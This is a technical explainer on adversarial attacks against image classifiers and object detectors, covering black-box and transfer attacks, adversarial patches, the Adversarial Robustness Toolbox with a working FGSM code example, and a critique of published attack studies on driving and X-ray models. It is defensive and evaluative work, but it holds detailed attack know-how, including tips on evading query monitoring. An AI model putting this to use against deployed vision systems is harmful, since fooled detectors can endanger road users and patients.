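An attacker without access to a model's gradients could estimate them by raising and lowering one pixel value at a time and seeing how the output changes. For a 224-by-224 colour image, this takes 301,056 queries per gradient. Practical black-box attacks use searches that need fewer queries. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (Kotyan, 2023) divides them into score-based attacks, where the attacker sees the probability of every class, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the predicted class.

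SimBA, short for Simple Black-box Attack, is score-based. It picks a direction at random, such as one colour value of one pixel, and adds a fixed amount ε. If the probability of the correct class falls, it keeps the change. If not, it tries subtracting ε, and if that doesn't help either, it moves on to another direction. Suppose ε is 0.1 and SimBA starts with the second value in the example. Adding 0.1 lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.1, so SimBA keeps the change. Adding 0.1 to the first value raises the score, but subtracting 0.1 lowers it to −0.1, and the attack succeeds. This takes three queries after the initial query on the original input.

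SimBA uses one or two queries to test each direction. If it changes one value at a time and keeps k changes, k values differ from the original, none by more than ε, and the L2 size of the total change is ε√k. This is why Yan and Yin list the method under L0, L2 and L∞. The attack works because many directions lower the probability of the correct class, so an attacker can make progress without knowing which ones will help.

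The pixel attack changes very few pixels but may change them a lot. Its best-known form alters only one, so a candidate solution is five numbers: the pixel's row, its column, and its new red, green and blue values. Kotyan describes how attackers without access to the model's parameters use evolutionary search methods such as differential evolution. Differential evolution starts with a random population of candidates and combines them to make new ones. For instance, it can combine three candidates a, b and c into a + F(b − c), where F is a fixed number such as 0.5. A new candidate replaces an old one if it lowers the probability of the correct class further. A population of 400 over 100 generations would take about 40,000 queries.

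In the three-input example, an attacker who may change only one value should choose the second, because it has the largest weight. It must rise from 0.4 to just above 0.533. This is the smallest change in L0, but it moves a single value further than any successful FGSM, BIM or DeepFool change did.

HopSkipJump is decision-based, so it has no probabilities to follow. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, which may look nothing like the original, and moves towards the original while keeping the answer wrong. Each round has three parts:

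1. A binary search along the line between the current image and the original finds a point on the boundary. It repeatedly halves the interval that contains the change of answer.
2. The attack adds small random changes u to that point and queries the model on each. It averages the changes, counting u as positive if the answer is wrong and as negative if it is right. The average points roughly away from the region where the model is right.
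3. The attack steps in that direction, shortening the step if the answer would become right, and starts the next round.

If the attack on the example starts from (0, 1, 1), which the model puts in the other class, the first binary search ends at about (0.405, 0.514, 0.433). This point is 0.20 from the original, nearly twice the shortest distance of 0.107. Later rounds remove most of the excess distance.

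The second part takes the most queries. ART begins with 100 random changes and runs 50 rounds by default. The number of changes grows with the square root of the round number, so the total is about 24,000 queries, plus those for the binary searches. The first five rounds account for only about 840 of these, so an attacker who can accept a more visible change can stop early. If a service limits or monitors queries, the attack's last improvements are the hardest to obtain.

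### Transfer between models

A transfer attack needs no queries to the target, because the attacker computes the change on a substitute model. If both models are linear, with weights w in the target and v in the substitute, an FGSM change computed on the substitute lowers the target's score by ε times the sum of w_i · sign(v_i). Whether the change also fools the target therefore depends on the signs of the substitute's weights, but not on their sizes.

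If the three-input model is the target and the substitute has weights (1, −2, 0.5), the signs of their weights all match, so FGSM produces the same change as a direct attack and lowers the target's score to −0.2. A second substitute, with weights (−1, −2, 1), has the wrong sign for the first weight. FGSM with this substitute lowers the target's score only to 0.2, so the target still classifies the input correctly.

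Deep networks trained on similar data tend to respond similarly to the same adversarial changes, because they share many of the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues studied. The similarity is never complete, and it varies with the networks' designs, their training data and how each system resizes or crops its images.

Transfer also depends on the attack method. DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the substitute's boundary, and the target's boundary may be further away. If the first substitute has a bias of 0.25, its score for the original input is 0.1. DeepFool's change brings that score to zero but lowers the target's score only from 0.4 to 0.24. A Carlini-Wagner attack on the substitute with a margin of κ = 0.5 makes the change six times longer and lowers the target's score to −0.57. An attacker who expects to transfer an example therefore has a reason to use a margin, although it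 requires a larger change.

Repeated gradient steps can exploit peculiarities of the substitute that no other model shares, so an attack that is stronger against the substitute isn't always stronger against the target. Yan and Yin describe the momentum iterative method, which adds part of the previous gradients to each new one so that a peculiarity at one point has less influence on the path. ART's PGD has an optional momentum setting. Other methods average over shifted or resized copies of the image, or attack several substitutes together. For the latter, ART can treat a group of models as one classifier.

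Targeted transfer is harder than untargeted transfer. An untargeted attack can transfer if the two models have boundaries in roughly the same direction from the input, but a targeted attack also requires the same class on the other side of both boundaries. A transfer rate therefore applies to a particular pair of models, attack and goal, and is weak evidence about a different target, such as the proprietary model in a car.

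### Losses for object detectors

An object detector's loss has to cover all its candidate boxes. DETR-ResNet50, the detector in the Infosys tests, produces a fixed number of boxes and has "no object" as a possible label. During training, the software matches candidates to the real objects in the image. For a matched candidate, the loss is the cross-entropy for the correct label plus a penalty for the distance between the predicted box and the real one. For an unmatched candidate, the correct label is "no object".

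The following example uses invented numbers for one car and one stretch of empty road. It leaves out the penalty for box position and gives both candidates equal weight.

| Result | Candidate on the car | Candidate on empty road | Classification loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | Car 0.90, cat 0.02, no object 0.08 | No object 0.98, pedestrian 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Car removed | Car 0.30, cat 0.05, no object 0.65 | Unchanged | 1.22 |
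| Car relabelled | Car 0.10, cat 0.80, no object 0.10 | Unchanged | 2.32 |
| Pedestrian added | Unchanged | No object 0.20, pedestrian 0.80 | 1.71 |

Every kind of error raises an object detector's full loss, including moving a box off a car that is still labeled correctly. An untargeted attack such as FGSM or PGD adds up the gradients from all the candidate boxes and changes the input in whichever direction raises the total loss fastest, so the attacker doesn't choose whether the detector misses a car or reports a pedestrian who isn't there.

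A targeted attacker writes a false list of objects and changes the image to lower the loss for that list. It is a removal attack if the list omits a car that is in the image, an appearing attack if it adds a pedestrian at a chosen position, and a relabelling attack if it keeps the car's box but labels it "cat". The attacker can also use a narrower loss that ignores the rest of the scene, such as the "car" probability of the candidates that overlap one vehicle.

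An attack can raise the total loss sharply by shifting predicted boxes in the background while the detector still finds the car ahead. For a driving system, the relevant measure is whether the detector misses or falsely reports an object that would change how the vehicle moves.

### Patches and expectation over transformation

The attacks described so far compute a change for one stored image. An adversarial patch is a pattern that covers part of a scene and has to work in many images. The patch is limited in area, but each pixel inside it can take any value. A 50-by-50-pixel patch covers about 5% of a 224-by-224-pixel image.

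The published objective for a targeted patch p is to maximise

E[log P(y | A(p, x, l, t))].

Here A rotates, resizes or otherwise transforms the patch by a transformation t and places it on image x at location l, and P is the probability the model gives to the attacker's chosen class y. E is the average over many images, locations and transformations, a method called expectation over transformation. Nicolae and colleagues describe ART's version, which averages the predictions and gradients over random transformations of the input, then passes the averages to the attack.

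Averaging over views changes which pattern is best. Suppose the score for the correct class is 0.4 and a camera sees a sign equally often from the front and at an angle. Pattern A lowers the score by 1.0 from the front but raises it by 0.4 at an angle. Pattern B lowers it by 0.5 in both views. An attack on the front view alone would produce A, which fails at an angle because the score there rises to 0.8. Averaging over both views produces B, which lowers the score by 0.5 on average, compared with 0.3 for A, and gives a wrong answer in both views. The amount of computation rises with the number of views, because every view needs its own gradient.

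The average covers only the simulated transformations. For example, ART includes a patch attack on object detectors that simulates cropping, brightness changes and rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. A sign seen from a passing car is more often slightly tilted, blurred or partly in shadow. Kotyan adds that a camera can lose fine detail when it digitises a scene, so a physical attack may need a larger and coarser pattern.

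### The methods compared

The costs for ART are for one image at the library's default settings.

| Method | Norm | Access | Cost | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞; L1 and L2 in ART | Gradients | 1 gradient | Quick checks and adversarial training |
| BIM | L∞ | Gradients | 100 gradients in ART | Search within a fixed budget |
| PGD | L∞, L1 or L2 | Gradients | 100 gradients per start in ART | Standard test within a fixed budget |
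| DeepFool | L2 | Gradients of several logits | Up to 10 gradients per step in ART | Estimating the distance to the nearest error |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | L2 | Gradients of logits | About 100 gradients in ART, plus forward passes | Strong tests with a small change |
| SimBA | L0, L2 or L∞ | Class probabilities | 1 or 2 queries per direction | Simple attack on a service that returns scores |
| Pixel attack | L0 | Class probabilities | Often thousands of queries | Testing sensitivity to a few pixels |
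| HopSkipJump | L2 or L∞ | Predicted class | About 24,000 queries in ART, fewer if stopped early | Attack on a service that returns only labels |
| Patch with expectation over transformation | None; limited by area | Usually gradients | One gradient per view and step | Changes that must work from several views |

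## What the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox does

The attacks described so far use only a model's predictions and, for white-box attacks, a gradient. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) puts each model in a wrapper, called an estimator, that provides these in the same form whichever machine learning library the model comes from. The same FGSM code can then attack a PyTorch network, a TensorFlow network or a scikit-learn logistic regression.

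### How an estimator works

The toolbox's *art.estimators* documentation page lists the functions these wrappers share. *predict* returns the model's output, *compute_loss* returns the loss, and *loss_gradient* returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A PyTorch estimator converts images from numerical arrays to PyTorch's format, uses PyTorch to compute the gradient and converts the result back to an array. Whichever library the model uses, the FGSM code calls *loss_gradient* once, takes the signs, multiplies them by ε and adds the result to the image.

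Some models have no useful gradient. A random forest returns the same prediction across whole regions of possible inputs, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. ART can wrap a random forest, but the user has to choose an attack that needs only the model's predictions, such as HopSkipJump. For a model on somebody else's server, ART has a black-box estimator, which needs only a function that takes an input and returns a prediction. According to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI, this estimator also accepts recorded pairs of inputs and predictions. Recorded pairs are enough for an attack that analyses existing predictions, but HopSkipJump needs the live function because it uses predictions for new images.

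### A minimal run

The code below attacks a PyTorch image classifier with FGSM. Before running it, the user loads the network (*model*), test images with values from 0 to 1 (*x_test*) and their correct class numbers (*y_test*). The network takes normalised colours, so *mean* and *std* hold each colour channel's average and standard deviation.

```python
import numpy as np
import torch
from art.estimators.classification import PyTorchClassifier
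from art.attacks.evasion import FastGradientMethod

classifier = PyTorchClassifier(
    model=model,
    loss=torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss(),
    input_shape=(3, 224, 224),
    nb_classes=1000,
    clip_values=(0.0, 1.0),
    preprocessing=(mean, std),
)

attack = FastGradientMethod(estimator=classifier, eps=8/255)
x_adv = attack.generate(x=x_test)

clean = np.mean(np.argmax(classifier.predict(x_test), axis=1) == y_test)
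robust = np.mean(np.argmax(classifier.predict(x_adv), axis=1) == y_test)
```

The first block wraps the model and sets the pixel range. The next line creates the attack without running it. Calling *generate* runs the attack and returns the altered images. The last two lines compute clean accuracy and accuracy under this attack. To try PGD instead, the user changes the import and the line that creates the attack.

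The call to *generate* doesn't include the correct labels. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation explains that the attack uses the model's own predictions instead, to avoid "label leaking". If an attack uses the correct label, its changes to an image can contain a hint of that label, and a model trained on the altered images can learn to rely on that hint. But if the model already mistakes a truck for a car, the default attack pushes the image away from "car" and may push it back to "truck", which counts as a correct answer under attack. A tester can avoid this by attacking only the images that the model classified correctly at the start.

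### Settings that spoil the result

The toolbox runs without an error when some of its settings are wrong, and the results can look plausible. A common mistake is to enter a pixel range that doesn't match the images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 but the user enters (0, 255), an attack can raise a white pixel from 1.0 to 1.3, which is brighter than white. Some of the attack's successes may then come from images that no camera could produce or image file could store.

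The opposite mistake is to enter (0, 1) for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 255. The effect depends on the order of operations inside the attack. If clipping comes last, every value above 1 falls to 1 and the image turns almost black, so the model fails for a reason unrelated to the attack. If projection onto the budget comes last, no value moves by more than ε, and an ε of 0.3 is negligible on that scale. The user could wrongly conclude that the model is hopeless in the first case or very robust in the second.

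Another mistake is to normalise the images before they reach the wrapper. Many networks trained on ImageNet expect red values that have had 0.485 subtracted and then been divided by 0.229, so they run from about −2.1 to 2.2 instead of from 0 to 1. On this new scale, a budget of 8/255 allows a red value to change by only 1.8 levels in the original image, instead of the intended 8. With the *preprocessing* setting, the wrapper normalises the images itself, and ε stays on the original scale.

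The input scale can also legitimately differ. *Source code for heart_library.estimators.classification.pytorch*, from heart-library, which is built on ART, has an example that takes images with pixel values from 0 to 255 and lets the wrapper divide them by 255, so the right budget is 8 rather than 8/255.

Resizing belongs inside the wrapper for a similar reason. An ART notebook on nbviewer attacks a network with 32-by-32 images, which the wrapper enlarges to 224 by 224. The attacker can therefore change only the 3,072 values of the small image. If the user enlarged the images first, the attacker could change 150,528 values and add detail that a 32-by-32 image cannot hold.

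The default ε is 0.3, nearly ten times the usual benchmark budget for colour photographs. A budget of 0.3 is conventional for handwritten digits, where most pixels are close to pure black or pure white. After a change of 0.3, a black pixel is at most 0.3 and a white one at least 0.7, so a model can still tell them apart. A photograph has many shades in between, and the same change can erase the difference between a grey car and a grey road. PGD has a separate step size, so lowering ε alone isn't enough. With ε at 8/255 and a step of 0.1, each step is more than three times the budget, so the search can't try smaller changes.

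Two checks catch most of these errors. The first is to print the range of pixel values before and after the attack, along with the largest change to any pixel, which shouldn't exceed ε under an L∞ budget. The second is to run PGD with a budget of zero, which should give the same accuracy as on the unaltered images. ART's developers added this option to help users verify their set-up, according to release notes on Safety CLI.

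### Attacks and defences

| Module | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| *art.attacks.evasion* | Change the input of a finished model | FGSM, PGD, HopSkipJump, patches |
| *art.attacks.poisoning* | Change training data or the model | Backdoors, clean-label attacks |
| *art.attacks.extraction* | Copy a model through queries | Copycat CNN, Knockoff Nets |
| *art.attacks.inference* | Learn about the training data | Membership inference, model inversion |
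| *art.defences.preprocessor* | Clean up inputs before prediction | JPEG compression, feature squeezing |
| *art.defences.trainer* | Train a more robust model | Adversarial training with PGD |
| *art.defences.detector* | Flag suspicious inputs or training data | Activation clustering |
| *art.defences.postprocessor* | Make the model's answers less informative | Rounding the probabilities |
| *art.defences.transformer* | Derive a safer model from an existing one | Defensive distillation |
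| *art.estimators.certification* | Provide mathematical guarantees | Randomized smoothing |
| *art.metrics* | Measure robustness | Empirical robustness, CLEVER |

The evasion module is by far the largest. Nicolae and colleagues listed 17 attacks in version 1.0.0, and the current Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) documentation has 56 entries, although some are the same attack written for different libraries. Several target speech recognition, video, malware scanners or tables of data. GRAPHITE, one of the newer image attacks, designs stickers for physical objects and has a version that needs only the predicted class. It simulates blur, changes in brightness and rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. These are closer to what a passing camera would record than the quarter turns in ART's patch attack for object detectors, but GRAPHITE works on classifiers, not detectors.

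The inference module also includes attribute inference, in which the attacker knows part of a person's record and uses the model to work out the rest. IBM Research gives the example of a model trained on demographic data that could reveal someone's exact age or salary.

Preprocessing defences try to remove the attacker's change before the model sees the image. Feature squeezing, for example, rounds each pixel value down to one of a few levels. With 3 bits there are eight, at multiples of 1/7. If an attacker raises a value from 0.60 to 0.62, both values round down to 0.571 and the change disappears. But if the attacker lowers it to 0.56, it rounds down to 0.429, and the defence has increased the change from 0.04 to 0.14.

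Rounding also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would stop a gradient attack without making the model any safer. By default, ART applies the defence when it computes the prediction, but computes the gradient as if the defence had left the image unchanged (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, *art.defences.preprocessor*). This is a crude approximation, but it gives the attack a direction to follow.

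For adversarial training, ART replaces a share of each training batch with adversarial examples, half by default in version 1.0.0. A detector leaves the model unchanged and looks for signs of an attack. The simplest kind is a second classifier trained to distinguish clean inputs from adversarial ones.

Activation clustering looks for backdoors in training data. It runs every training example through the model, records the outputs of the last hidden layer and groups them by predicted class. It then divides each class into two clusters. If a backdoor makes the model read some pictures of a 4 with a small dot as a 5, those pictures tend to form their own cluster, because the model uses different features to classify them than it uses for real 5s. The method produces two clusters even for clean data, so it checks their relative sizes and the distance between them before flagging one as suspicious.

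### Empirical robustness and CLEVER

Empirical robustness is the average size of the successful changes relative to the size of the images. If I is the set of images on which the attack succeeded, x the original and x′ the altered image, then

ER = (1/|I|) Σ ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖, summed over the images in I.

The three-input example used earlier had an L2 size of 0.707. DeepFool's change of 0.107 gives an empirical robustness of 0.15, while FGSM's change of 0.173 gives 0.24. The model is the same in both cases, so the score depends on the attack as well as the model. The score also leaves out images on which the attack failed, so a model that is fooled on one image in 100 can get the same score as one that is fooled on all of them. A report should therefore also give the attack success rate.

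CLEVER doesn't run an attack. It estimates a distance within which no change can alter the model's answer. Let Z_C be the logit of the predicted class and Z_y the logit of another class. The attacker has to close the gap between them, and the steepest slope of that gap near the image limits how fast a change can close it. CLEVER estimates the slope in batches:

1. It picks random points within a radius R of the image and computes the gradient of Z_C − Z_y at each one.
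2. It keeps the largest gradient size from each batch.
3. It fits a statistical distribution for extreme values to these maxima and uses the fit to estimate the largest slope anywhere within R, written μ.

The score is the smaller of (Z_C − Z_y)/μ and R. For an untargeted attack, CLEVER repeats the calculation for every other class and keeps the lowest score. In the three-input example, the gap is 0.4 and the slope is √14 everywhere, so the score is 0.107, the same as the shortest distance that DeepFool found. A deep network's slope varies from point to point, so if the random points miss a steep region, μ is too low and the score is too high. A CLEVER score is therefore an estimate, unlike the certificates from randomized smoothing or a proven Lipschitz constant.

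ART also measures loss sensitivity, the average size of the loss gradient over a test set, and has a method for verifying the robustness of decision-tree ensembles.

### From IBM to the Linux Foundation

IBM Research released ART in 2018. Early versions dealt mostly with evasion, and IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* announced the library's first defence against poisoning, activation clustering. Version 1.0, released in 2019, extended the library from neural networks to models such as decision trees. IBM donated the project to the Linux Foundation in the summer of 2020. Version 1.4, released later that year, was the first to cover all four threats, and it added support for object detection and speech recognition. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency has funded part of the work. Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* describes ART as a graduated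 project of the LF AI & Data Foundation, the Linux Foundation's branch for artificial intelligence.

According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, that version added the GREAT Score, a robustness measure that uses a generative model, and support for YOLO object detectors from version 8 onwards. It also removed support for TensorFlow v1 and MXNet, along with any tools that worked only with them. The documentation still lists both libraries as supported, so a new user may look for attacks that no longer exist. Older tutorials can fail because the developers replaced the *art.classifiers* module with *art.estimators*.

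Version 1.20.1 of ART came out on 7 July 2025. Download statistics for the IBM Research library list it as the latest version, with about 27,700 downloads over 30 days. Over a third of the downloads in a three-month period were of older versions, which matters when comparing results because Nicolae and colleagues promise consistent benchmarks only between releases that share the first two parts of the version number. The code was last changed on 12 December 2025, according to an index entry for their paper checked on 9 June 2026. People still use ART, but development appears to have slowed almost to a stop.

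### The 2026 security flaws

ART includes a component that tests a model's robustness on Kubeflow, a platform for running machine learning jobs on a cluster of computers. NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), published on 12 May 2026 in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in how this component loads models. A PyTorch model file can contain Python objects as well as numbers, and some objects run code when a program opens the file. The component doesn't restrict loading to the numbers, so anyone who can replace the model file can run code on the machine that tests it. The flaw affects all versions up to 1.20.1.

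vuln.today's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox CVE-2026-31229* (2026) gives two severity ratings out of 10: 9.8 from MITRE, the organisation that runs the numbering system for such flaws, and 8.8 from the software company Red Hat. It lists no patch and no confirmed exploitation. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026) named no fixed version either when it was last updated on 8 July 2026. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists two more flaws in the same component, also rated 9.8, in which the code runs text from its settings as if it were part of the program.

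The ratings overstate the danger for most users, because someone who attacks their own model in a notebook, as in the minimal run, doesn't use the Kubeflow component. But an organisation that uses it and lets outsiders upload models for testing is at serious risk until a fix appears.

### Other tools and what ART leaves out

Foolbox and CleverHans are smaller libraries that concentrate on evasion attacks. The Foolbox documentation includes PGD and simple baselines such as lowering an image's contrast, which show whether a model fails under changes computed without gradients. Either library is reasonable for a researcher who only wants to measure robust accuracy. PyTorch users can also use Torchattacks. *adversarial-attacks-pytorch*, a page that compares it with ART, says ART has defences and metrics that Torchattacks lacks but is harder to learn and possibly slower. ART is the better fit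 for a team that also wants to test poisoning, model extraction or membership inference.

ART has no module for prompt injection, so testing chatbots and AI agents requires different tools. NVIDIA's garak sends a language model large sets of prepared prompts and checks the answers for signs of failure. Microsoft's PyRIT can automate longer conversations in which a second model writes the attacker's messages.

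ART also evaluates just the model's output. It can show that a detector no longer finds a pedestrian in an image, but it doesn't simulate the vehicle, its brakes or the road. To find out whether the car would hit the pedestrian, a tester has to connect ART to a driving simulator or a real vehicle.

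## Controlled tests with ART on driving images and X-rays

Ahmed and colleagues at Infosys's Responsible AI Office in Bangalore used ART 1.18.1 to attack an object detector for street scenes and a classifier for X-rays of broken bones. Both tests used stored images, so they show what happens when an attacker can edit the pixels directly.

### The Infosys experiments

The detector, DETR-ResNet50, uses a convolutional network to turn the photograph into a coarse grid of features. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then converts the grid into labelled boxes. The team downloaded the trained detector from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and drew 100 images at random from the 22,200 in a public self-driving dataset. The X-ray model, a convolutional network with a stated accuracy of about 99%, distinguishes ten types of fracture. The team attacked it on 100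 randomly chosen X-rays.

Ahmed and colleagues ran each attack first with ART's default settings and then with settings chosen by hand to cause a wrong answer with as little change to the image as possible. They report one success rate per attack, apparently for the second run. The mean perturbation is the average absolute change over all pixel values, on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Model | Attack | Hand-set strength and length | Success | Mean perturbation |
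|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | FGSM | ε = 0.1, one step | 99% | 0.092 |
| Detector | PGD | ε = 0.1, 100 steps of 0.1 | 100% | 0.064 |
| Detector | BIM | ε = 0.1, 100 steps of 0.05 | 100% | 0.058 |
| X-rays | BIM | ε = 1.0, 10 steps of 0.005 | 99% | 0.0187 |
| X-rays | DeepFool | Up to 500 steps | 99% | 0.0973 |
| X-rays | FGSM | ε = 0.03, one step | 95% | 0.0175 |
| X-rays | Carlini-Wagner L2 | Up to 20 values of c, 10 iterations each | 83% | 0.0040 |
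| X-rays | Pixel attack | Up to 10 iterations | 61% | 0.0002 |
| X-rays | SimBA | Strength 0.125, up to 3,000 iterations | 47% | 0.0075 |

Choosing the settings by hand didn't always reduce the noise. The published SimBA and Carlini-Wagner examples from the hand-set runs look noisier than those made with the default settings. There are no success rates for the default runs, so it's unclear whether the extra noise fooled the model more often.

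### What the mean perturbations measure

FGSM changes every pixel value by exactly ε, unless the gradient entry is zero or the value reaches the limit of the valid range. The mean change of 0.092 on the street scenes therefore mostly reflects the team's choice of 0.1 for ε. With ε at 0.05, the mean would have been about 0.046, however robust the detector was. On the X-rays, the mean is a smaller share of ε, 0.0175 out of 0.03, probably because X-rays contain large black areas. A black pixel can't get any darker, so roughly half of the changes to black pixels have no effect.

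The step sizes are enough to explain BIM's lower mean on the street scenes, which Ahmed and colleagues read as a slight advantage over PGD in stealth. PGD's step of 0.1 leaves only three possible positions for each pixel value. If the gradient's signs flipped at random during the run, each position would be equally likely and the average change would be (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/3, or 0.067. BIM's step of 0.05 allows five positions, and the same calculation gives 0.060. The reported means of 0.064 and 0.058 are each about 4% lower, and clipping at black and white could account for that. Halving BIM's step again would lower its predicted mean to 0.056, but the largest change to a pixel could still be 0.1. The close match also suggests that many pixel values were jumping back and forth instead of settling, which is a sign that both steps were too long.

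The X-ray run of BIM has a different problem. Its ε of 1.0 lets any pixel go from black to white, so it sets no limit. The ten steps of 0.005 set the actual limit, because together they can move a value by no more than 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 levels in an image file. BIM's 99% and FGSM's 95% therefore come from different budgets, 0.05 and 0.03, so comparing them doesn't show how much the repeated steps helped.

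The pixel attack has by far the lowest mean, and Ahmed and colleagues conclude that its changes are especially hard to detect. But the mean is taken over the whole image, so an attack that alters only a few pixels can have a low mean even if those changes are easy to see. In a 224-by-224 colour image, turning nine black pixels white changes 27 of the 150,528 values by the maximum amount, yet gives a mean of only 0.00018. A radiologist might well notice a white speck on a black background, while a change of 0.004 spread over the whole X-ray would be invisible. The number of altered pixels and the largest change to any of them would describe this attack better. The study's smoothing filters also undid this attack more easily than any other.

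DeepFool's mean of 0.097 is probably a mistake. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, yet this figure is more than five times FGSM's average. The team also set the factor that pushes an image past the decision boundary to 1 + 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to exactly 1, and that could only make the change smaller. In the same study's tests of defences, the DeepFool images have means between 0.001 and 0.018. The higher figure could come from a scaling error or a different set of images, but the published details don't show which. Until somebody repeats the run, there's no good reason to rank DeepFool as the most visible of the six attacks.

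### What the success rates leave out

The team ran Carlini-Wagner with no limit on how much it could change the image, so if it runs for long enough it should fool the classifier on practically every X-ray. Its 83% success rate mainly shows that the search stopped too early on 17 of them. For attacks without such a limit, Carlini and colleagues advise reporting the size of the change instead of the success rate. The pixel attack's 61% is also hard to interpret, because the team cut its search from 100 iterations to 10.

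The bigger problem with the detector results is that the study never defines success, which could mean anything from one wrong label to the detector missing every object. Suppose each image contains ten objects, each object has an independent 37% chance of being missed, and one miss counts as success. The attack would succeed on 99% of the images even though the detector still found 63% of the objects.

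*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, lists two common measures that avoid this problem: the disappearance rate, which is the share of objects the detector misses completely after the attack, and the drop in average precision. To calculate average precision, a tester matches predicted boxes to real objects and divides the area each pair of boxes shares by the total area they cover. A prediction counts as correct if its label is right and this overlap passes a threshold such as 0.5. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. The tester plots precision against recall as the detector accepts less and less confident boxes, and average precision is the area under that curve. The mean over all classes gives one score for the detector.

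Ahmed and colleagues quote an average precision of 42.0 out of 100 for their detector, but that score comes from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They give no score for the 100 street scenes, before or after the attacks, so there's no way to know how many objects the detector missed in the unaltered images.

The X-ray test has a similar gap. The study doesn't state whether the 99% accuracy was measured on images kept out of training, or whether the 100 attacked X-rays came from the training set. A network can memorise its training images and do worse on images from new patients. If the classifier got some of the 100 wrong before the attacks, the study may also have counted those errors as successful attacks.

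Samples of 100 leave a lot of uncertainty too. For SimBA's 47 successes, the standard error is √(0.47 × 0.53/100), or about 0.05, so a 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from 37% to 57%. This formula breaks down near 100%, but even a perfect score leaves uncertainty, since an attack with a true success rate of 97% would still succeed on all 100 images about one time in 20. The difference between FGSM's 99% and the 100% of the other two detector attacks is a single image and is not meaningful.

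The study also has no random-noise control, which is needed to show that the attack does more damage than random changes of the same strength. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, noise alone might well make the detector miss small or distant objects.

The study's results give little support to one of its closing lessons, that black-box techniques make adversarial examples easy to create even without detailed knowledge of the model. Seven of the nine runs used gradients, including all three on the detector. SimBA and the pixel attack, which need only the model's predictions, had the two lowest success rates.

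Several of the background references are also wrong. The one for certified robustness is a paper on segmenting 3D medical images, and the one for detecting attacks is about the bias-variance trade-off in statistics. Most of the attack definitions cite the detector's download page. These errors don't affect the measurements, but together with the DeepFool figure they suggest that nobody checked the text closely.

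The main finding is still believable. Someone with full access to these models can use standard ART attacks to make them fail on most stored images, at least when the changes are larger than those in most benchmarks. The study doesn't show how much of each street scene the detector lost, how small a change would have been enough or whether an outsider could do the same.

### The same detector with smaller changes

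Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) answered the question about size with a much larger test of DETR-ResNet50. In *Corrupting Attention*, they attacked the detector on the 5,000 validation images of COCO. They limited the change to each pixel value to 8/255, less than a third of the Infosys limit, and took only ten steps of 2/255. They measured average precision at overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and took the mean. They included the missing control, random noise with the same limit.

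Their attack exploits attention, the way a transformer combines information from different parts of an image. At each location in the feature grid, the network scores every other location, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to mix in information from those locations. The attack first runs the detector on the unaltered image, finds the locations inside the predicted boxes, records their scores and sets a corrupted version of those scores as the target. It then uses PGD to change the pixels until the network's scores approach the target. This second stage doesn't use the detector's predictions.

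| Input to DETR-ResNet50 | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 42.1 |
| Random noise | 39.9 |
| AFOG, the strongest earlier attack | 4.1 |
| Attention scores shuffled | 2.58 |
| Highest score moved to the least relevant location | 2.48 |
| Order of the scores reversed | 1.28 |
| All scores made equal | 0.97 |

Random noise lowered the detector's score by 2.2 points, while the best attack with the same budget lowered it by 41.1. This comparison is far better evidence that the direction of the change matters than a success rate without a control. The attack also did more damage with a quarter of the budget than AFOG did with the full budget, so changes of about two levels per pixel value made the detector nearly useless.

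Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in attention itself, because all four ways of corrupting it worked. But the experiment doesn't fully isolate attention. The altered pixels pass through the convolutional network first, so the attack can change the attention scores only by distorting the features that network produces. Those distorted features could harm detection even if the attention weights stayed the same.

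The results are more mixed for attackers without access to the model. Changes computed on DETR-ResNet50 lowered the average precision of DINO, a newer transformer detector, from 49.2 to 12.2. Changes computed on DINO lowered DETR-ResNet50's from 42.1 to 12.4. Both detectors used the same type of convolutional network, ResNet-50, which may have made transfer easier. Most of the older attacks that the paper lists as using a substitute model lowered DETR-ResNet50's average precision to between 12.7 and 28.6, despite having about twice the budget.

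*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) measured how well attacks built on one model transfer to others, using COCO and KITTI, a collection of real driving images. Its scores give an attack's effect as a percentage of its effect on the model used to build it. PGD changes of up to 0.03, computed on DETR-ResNet50, scored between 93% and 99% on three other versions of DETR with the driving images. On Faster R-CNN, an older convolutional detector, they scored 78% with the driving images and 55% with COCO images. An attacker who knows what kind of detector a car uses therefore has a considerable advantage, even without a copy of it.

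### When a lower score doesn't mean a missed pedestrian

Average precision can exaggerate the danger of an attack. Suppose a patch on a pedestrian's clothes makes the detector draw its box around only the top 40% of the body. The overlap with the correct box is 0.4, below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the score counts both a missed person and a false alarm. A car that received this box could still brake, because the box shows that someone is ahead. The score also falls if the detector splits one correct box into several partial ones.

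*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that ignores such errors. It counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches that person's true box, and an image as a success if at least one person in it is hidden.

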